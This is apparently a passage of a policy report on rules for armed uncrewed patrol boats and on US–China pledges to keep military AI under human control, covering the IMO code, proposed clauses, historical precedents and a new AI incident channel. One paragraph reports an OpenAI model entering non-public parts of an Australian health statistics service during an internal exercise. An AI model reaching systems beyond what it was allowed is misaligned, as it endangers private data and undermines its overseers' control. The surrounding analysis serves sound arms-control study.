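Civilian regulators have made some progress. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the voluntary code took effect on 1 July and keeps the master responsible for the ship at all times, even when the master is ashore. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

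In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) notes that the code excludes warships, so it would not directly benefit the two patrol boats. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman also finds that the code contradicts itself by defining an autonomous ship as one that acts without human intervention while requiring human oversight. A ship might also lose its right of innocent passage through a coastal state's waters if its sensors unintentionally collect information about that state, and patrol drones carry many sensors.

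The code still matters to navies because INCSEA, CUES and the US–China rules all borrow from civilian rules. In early 2024 the IMO planned binding rules for 2028, according to CNAS. It now hopes to adopt them by July 2030 and bring them into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records that several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee also ran out of time to design the trial phase meant to supply evidence for the binding version, and postponed that work to its December 2026 session.

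Operators do not always give basic notice, even in their own country's waters. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reported that the US Coast Guard had found several uncrewed operations near major West Coast ports whose operators had not coordinated with local authorities. The Coast Guard strongly recommended that operators contact those authorities beforehand.

### The clauses and who would break them

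CNAS recommends starting with an American declaration, alongside similar ones from allies such as Japan and Australia. Small amendments to the US–China texts would come next, followed by a fuller agreement.

The simplest change would be to extend the existing texts to uncrewed craft, so that a reckless pass near a drone would breach them just as one near a crewed aircraft does. Off the Chinese coast, Beijing would gain most from ignoring the extended rules, because it wants American surveillance to stop. The drone's cameras would usually record a breach, as they did before the 2023 MQ-9 collision, but the drone's owner would control the footage.

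A fuller agreement would also provide working frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could talk to uncrewed ones. An owner who wanted to hide a drone or keep a rival uncertain would benefit from leaving it silent. Anyone who could see the drone and called it would notice the silence, though a broken radio has the same effect. False broadcasts are harder to detect, but a rival can check the claimed position against its own radar. The IMO expects rules for a newer ship-tracking system with authentication to take effect in January 2028, which should make false positions harder to send.

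Both sides would be tempted to break a ban on blinding sensors, because a laser or jammer can make a surveillance drone useless without leaving a wreck. The drone would record the loss of its picture or signal, but sun glare or a faulty receiver might leave a similar record. An accusation would be much stronger if a second craft had located the source of the beam.

Shugart also proposes a notice that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that it is no longer under effective control. An honest owner would want to send one so that the rival treats whatever happens next as an accident, but it might keep quiet to hide a weakness or to stop the rival from seizing a helpless craft. A dishonest owner could send a false notice and steer a craft it still controls into disputed water. The rival would detect a missing notice from erratic movement, and might detect a false one from a suspiciously purposeful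 course. Giving the rival a right to tow or disable the craft would make false notices riskier, but it would also discourage honest ones.

Unarmed zones are areas where neither side's drones may carry weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had earlier suggested closing some areas to autonomous craft, but recognised that a state might see staying out as weakening its claim. Unarmed zones let each side keep a presence. Shugart doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent zones and suggests that either could announce one during a crisis. A side that secretly kept its weapons would gain a large advantage if fighting broke out, and the other side might not detect a missile inside the hull, though it would see a gun on deck.

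The ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft would be very hard to verify. A state that feared losing its other nuclear forces to a surprise attack might gain by hiding nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, and a rival might learn of it only through spies. CNAS recommends the ban anyway. This is defensible because a state that already wants people in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little by promising to keep them there. General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that he expected the new B-21 bomber to have a crew and liked having a "man in the loop". But one expert warned that the clause might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

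Under a "shoot second" rule, a drone would fire only after being fired upon. Horowitz and Scharre thought a state could announce this rule on its own, and that the result could be stable if every state did so. Cheating could give a state a large advantage, because the first salvo may decide a naval battle. Other states would detect a breach only when the drone fired, and its owner could then claim that the other side had shot first. CNAS also lists rules for firing among the things that are hard to verify, and its report does not include "shoot second" among the measures it names for a fuller agreement.

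Either side could suspend any of these measures at any time, except the nuclear ban. A government could then withdraw openly instead of cheating, which would at least warn its rival. But the rival might take the suspension as preparation for an attack.

### Two armed drones near a shoal

Suppose two rival states each send an armed drone boat towards a shoal that both claim. The boats are 10 kilometres apart on courses that cross at right angles, each travelling at 30 knots, and will collide in about seven and a half minutes. Each broadcasts its position and a signal that it is armed and uncrewed, and checks the other's broadcast against its own radar.

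The northern boat has the southern one on its starboard side, so it should give way. With four minutes left it has not turned, because its rudder has jammed. It automatically sends the out-of-control notice, and the southern boat stops relying on the crossing rule, turns away and passes well behind. The two navies discuss the fault the next day.

If the northern boat's radio fails as well, the southern boat faces an armed craft that neither turns nor answers. The collision regulations require a vessel with the right of way to act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, so the southern boat should still turn. If it turns too late and the boats scrape, the outcome depends on whether the shoot-second rule counts contact as an attack. If it does, a jammed rudder leads to a gunfight, but if it does not, either owner can ram the other's boats without drawing fire.

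The rule can also fail when nobody cheats. If the southern boat wrongly registers a hit and shoots, the northern boat has come under fire and shoots back, and both have followed their instructions. If each boat makes this mistake once in 1,000 encounters, and such boats meet 1,000 times a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year is 86%. Requiring two independent sensors to agree, each with the same error rate, would cut that to about 0.2%, but a real collision would probably trigger both sensors at once.

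### What the exercise found

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise at the Washington workshop. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, and the United States was sending ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both countries had many autonomous systems in the area. The players split into groups and imagined how the crisis might unfold, depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

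The measures looked least useful once the crisis was severe. Shugart thinks both governments might then set them aside so they could keep using drones as a low-stakes way to show resolve. He still expects the measures to help in calmer times, when they could prevent the kind of incident that starts a crisis.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports the conclusion that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refuses them or agrees and then cheats. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would probably give up little by doing so, since it would likely program its drones that way anyway. A public declaration would also put pressure on Beijing. Even if only one side is careful, there should be fewer accidents, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes even among reckless drivers.

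The comparison with driving works if both sides want to get past each other. It works less well in a game of Chicken, where a rival can safely hold course if the other side has promised always to turn away. If American drones would behave the same way without a declaration, making one mainly changes what Beijing knows. That knowledge helps a Chinese commander who wants to avoid a collision, but also one who wants to push the drone aside.

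One exercise cannot measure how much any clause helps, because the groups had different members as well as different rules, and the players had to imagine how machines and governments would behave. The finding about a full crisis is still believable because it fits what happened to an older set of rules for armed craft.

### Submarines and prize law

Horowitz and Scharre chose prize law as a precedent because it governed warships and privateers that spent long periods at sea, unable to ask for orders or be called back. Over several centuries, European states came to agree on rules about which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, how much force was acceptable and what happened to cargo and crews.

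Under those rules, a captain was supposed to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do this, and in the First World War Britain exploited the rule with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships. They waited for a submarine to surface and then opened fire.

Germany twice restrained its submarines under American pressure, then returned to unrestricted attacks in February 1917. The United States entered the war two months later. Detection was nearly certain and the eventual punishment was enormous, but the German leadership expected to win before the punishment mattered. It therefore gave future losses too little weight for the earlier compliance condition to hold.

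Some of the drone clauses have the same weakness. A drone that broadcasts its position reveals where it is, and in a crisis its owner would want to hide it again. An owner gives up much less by having a drone turn to avoid a collision, so the two sides might keep giving way after they stopped broadcasting. A sudden silence on the agreed frequencies could then be an early sign that one side expected a fight.

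### The firearms rule on the India–China border

India and China agreed in 1996 that neither side would open fire within two kilometres of their disputed frontier, and they confirmed limits on force in 2005. When their troops fought in June 2020, they used fists and clubs, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. The agreements may have helped prevent gunfire, but both countries also had nuclear weapons and strong reasons to avoid a larger war, so their troops might have held their fire without a written rule.

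Breaking the rule would have been obvious and risky, because everyone nearby would have heard a gunshot and the other side could have responded immediately. A comparable rule for drones would let them block and even bump each other but not shoot. Such a rule might survive a confrontation better than a ban on all contact, and a broken hull is a far smaller loss than 24 lives. It would also settle whether a scrape counts as an attack, though it would lead to more scrapes.

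CNAS reports that cooperation continued to break down after 2020, and that some Indians consider the agreements nearly meaningless because both sides regularly violate them. Breaking one rule can make each side less willing to follow the others. That is a reason to put the rule about giving way in a separate text from "shoot second", which a government would be far more tempted to break.

### Using a known rule against a machine

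A drone that always obeys a published rule is easy to exploit. If it must stay 500 metres from other vessels, three rival boats in a row can block it from a channel almost three kilometres wide. If it may shoot only after being shot at, somebody on a fishing boat could fire one rifle bullet, film the drone returning fire and release only that part of the video. Q-ships, which were armed ships disguised as merchant vessels, similarly exploited submarines' duty to surface before attacking merchant ships.

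One reply is to publish the rules for passing and keep the rules for firing secret. This fits the CNAS division, since a rival can check the passing rules but not the firing rules. Secrecy makes baiting more dangerous for the rival, but it also endangers an innocent crew that comes too close by mistake. The owner could instead program the drone to stop and call a person after several blocked attempts, which works as long as the communications link is up. A sealed log could help investigators determine who fired first, but only after a shooting has happened.

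People can be baited too, and Russian and Chinese pilots have spent years provoking American crews who follow published rules. A trained officer may notice that the same fishing boat has returned for the fifth time and change tactics, and a drone with shared records of past encounters might do the same. But a drone that adapts is less predictable, and predictability was the main reason for having the rules.

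More rules also create more possible violations to complain about. CNAS accepts that negotiations can use up trust, and that in a crisis one side might treat a violation as an excuse to escalate. Clear, visible rules reduce this risk by leaving less room for false accusations, but they cannot help if the accusing side wants an excuse to escalate.

China's attitude may be the largest obstacle. According to CNAS, Beijing tends to think that verification favours the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused inspections in the Soviet Union. Rules about visible conduct should be easier for China to accept because they need no inspectors. China also prefers multilateral arrangements, so the report suggests starting in the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, the group of navies that produced CUES, and later copying the result into the US–China texts.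 Shugart warns that China could become more suspicious if the United States made a declaration first.

At the IMO, China helped write the voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships. According to the IMO, China submitted draft certificates for the ships and their control centres, and the committee told its working group to base the final versions on them. China is evidently willing to help write safety rules for autonomous craft that carry freight.

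## Pledges of human control and the US–China channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing have no joint rule for how their armed autonomous systems should behave when the systems encounter each other. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their leaders made several statements that people should stay in control of AI, and the two governments agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Larger groups of states have endorsed longer declarations on military AI, none of them legally binding.

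### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The words come from a summary of the meeting, not a treaty, and neither side has to report anything or admit inspectors.

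The statement covers only the decision itself. US policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further and keeps a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Under the statement's narrower wording, software could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size, recommend a response and choose the targets, and a leader who accepted that advice a few minutes later would still have made the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement but also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

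Neither government could tell if the other broke this pledge, because nuclear command systems are among the secrets states guard most closely. The pledge may hold anyway, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. The most likely exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation in that case, but by most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

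### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement, as The Standard reported in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Officials held a session in New York that September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Biden administration had held one meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

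The New York session was part of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's later state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording below is from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

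| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese ministry kept the usual term. The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same systems. However, most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and under that definition the American text would not cover the software on a patrol boat.

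China's separate summary of the presidents' conversation says "AI must be kept under human control". Neither passage in the table mentions human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to them. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This memorandum may matter more for rival patrol boats than the AI channel, which came out of trade talks.

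### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

The day after the White House published its account, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By 17 November the governments had still not published a threshold, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had described the channel only in general terms, as a way for each government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

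A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An officer on duty therefore knew what to report and what the owner had to do.

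AI incidents are harder to define. EconoTimes mentions one from June 2026, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese government database, the company would first have to notice, then tell Washington. Washington would then have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report to Beijing, when an alert would amount to admitting it.

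A government could stay silent or send a false alert, as with the proposed "gone rogue" notice for drones, perhaps to blame a runaway model for its own deliberate cyberattack. Logs would help here too, but a state may be even less willing to share a powerful AI model's logs than a patrol boat's.

Alerts also need somebody to answer them. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. According to AsiaOne, she thinks nobody on the Chinese side wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, naming a duty officer in Beijing would help little unless that officer could respond without waiting for the leadership.

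A warning could help even if China did not reply. Unlike the American calls about the balloon, which sought an explanation from Beijing, an alert about an American model would give Chinese leaders information they needed to choose a response. They would at least know that Washington had called the incident an accident.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a separate date. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI risks at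 the summit but mentions no session of the dialogue. Officials may have held the exchange as part of the summit or postponed it.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described in three ways, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

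- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three would affect the two patrol boats in disputed water very differently. Under the first, a person would have to be involved in every decision to fire. Under the second, a boat could probably fire a few warning shots on its own, since these are hardly a major military action. The third applies only to the launch of an operation. If an admiral orders 50 armed boats out for a week and each meets ten other craft a day, that single human decision covers 3,500 encounters.

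The Chinese account also differs. Xinhua reports Xi's view that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. The part about Trump doesn't mention AI. Bessent may still be right, because summaries of such meetings leave things out, and China's disarmament ambassador had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But China has not publicly committed to any of Bessent's three versions, so it could later deny having accepted the strictest one.

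Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### How both sides can mean different things

A person can control a weapon by approving each shot, by watching it and stopping it when necessary, or by setting its limits before launch. These methods differ greatly in a fight that lasts seconds, but a government can describe any of them as human control.

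The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. For some weapons, such as a system that defends a ship against missiles, officials can conclude that a person exercises enough judgment by deciding to switch the system on.

China has used a narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they had five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Most analysts understand China to mean weapons with all five.

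A patrol boat that picks its own targets would escape the Chinese ban if it fired only at armed vessels and had a working off switch. It could also satisfy the American policy if senior officials had reviewed it. Both governments could field such a boat and sincerely say that people controlled it. But if the boat lost its link to shore, nobody could switch it off, and it would be much closer to the kind of weapon China calls unacceptable.

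The two governments may also disagree about what people need to control. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. When Xi speaks of human control, he may therefore mean control over both weapons and chatbots that spread forbidden ideas.

A recent precedent for an agreed phrase with two meanings is "strategic stability", the kind of relationship both governments endorsed after the Beijing summit in May. Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by it. She calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such vagueness can help two leaders finish a summit, but it is much less useful to a naval officer deciding whether a rival's boat fired autonomously.

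### Declarations by larger groups of states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree that they should test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, which the revised version dropped.

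The Netherlands hosted the first of a series of summits on military AI that same February in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but not ones that would hold them back against their adversaries.

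Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade at the UN in Geneva, under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed by consensus on a non-binding framework, according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, an AI-generated summary of news reports. Human rights groups said the document weakened protections for civilians. The 128 countries appear to be all the convention's members, including the United States, China and Russia. Any of these three could have blocked the text, so it probably contains little that any of them strongly opposed.

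The convention's members had scheduled a review conference for that November to consider the result of the talks. The conference also works by consensus, so a major military power could block any attempt to turn the framework into a binding treaty.

### What each text forbids

| Text | What it covers | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Leaving a decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | Not without spies |
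| US–China channel, September 2026 | Warnings about AI incidents; forbids nothing | Only by learning of an unreported incident some other way |
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Major military action with no person involved | It would see the action, but not who or what ordered it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing, training, oversight and the ability to switch systems off | Rarely, though a runaway drone would suggest one |
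| Autonomous weapons framework, September 2026 | Voluntary limits on autonomous weapons | Sometimes, if an attack hit civilians, but not whether a person chose the target |

None of these arrangements includes fixed penalties or inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain, raise it in the next round of talks or stop complying itself. INCSEA had no penalties either, but crews could photograph most breaches.

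Because a violation is so unlikely to be detected, a government will keep a pledge of human control only while it has no wish to break it. It is likely to keep the pledge for decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which leaders want to make themselves. It is less likely to do so for drones under heavy jamming, when waiting for a person's approval may mean losing the drone.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

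Two weeks before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Sisson proposed that only people should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the victim could struggle to tell this from an attack the other country had ordered. Jiang similarly suggested that AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance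 and healthcare should be protected.

These proposals name particular targets, so a victim would know that something forbidden might have happened, but it still could not tell whether a person had started the attack. A ban on all attacks against those systems would be easier to enforce, because the victim would only have to establish who was responsible. But both militaries would have to give up much more, and they may want to keep such attacks as an option in a war.

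Jiang also wanted both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that neither could use the same words to justify a different amount of autonomy. A useful definition would need to specify whether a person approves each attack, how much time that person has to consider it, and what the machine does if it loses contact. Negotiators might agree more easily on these points for one type of weapon than for all types.

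His third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side would mistake the response for an attack. A caller could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because an honest government may not know in the first minutes what its software has done, and a denial that turned out to be false could destroy trust.

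It is unclear who should take such a call. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. The September agreement grew out of talks led by economic officials.

### Whether vague pledges do any good

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, so it makes little sense to fault them for lacking the enforcement and verification of arms control. On this view, they succeed if they make each side more transparent to the other.

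Another argument is that officials need practice, as researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology say in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship (quoted in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). INCSEA's yearly meetings support this argument, since they continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. But regular contact can also stop when it is most needed, as when US–China military talks were suspended in 2022.

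A broad pledge may also give negotiators something to build on. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested that the two countries start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hold this back. Between 2024 and 2026, the pledges widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but their wording did not become more precise. The Trump administration has also limited how far the talks can go. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

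Critics worry that an unclear arrangement will fail in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, a technical fault could still look like an attack. This is a fair objection to the channel as it stood in November, but the governments could address it without inspections by publishing a short list of reportable incidents and testing the line regularly.

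False reassurance is harder to fix. Suppose half of all unexpected shots by drones come from software acting alone, and half from a person's order. A commander who believes that a pledge has eliminated nine-tenths of the software's shots will conclude that an unexpected shot is about 91% likely to be deliberate. If the rival has secretly ignored the pledge, the true figure is still 50%. The commander is therefore more likely to retaliate for an accident than if the two governments had made no pledge.

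An owner that has promised human control also has a reason to hide a malfunction, because reporting that the software fired by itself would mean admitting a broken promise. The pledge could avoid this by counting a prompt, honest report of an unauthorised shot as compliance. The 1971 agreement took a similar approach by requiring each side to report accidents.
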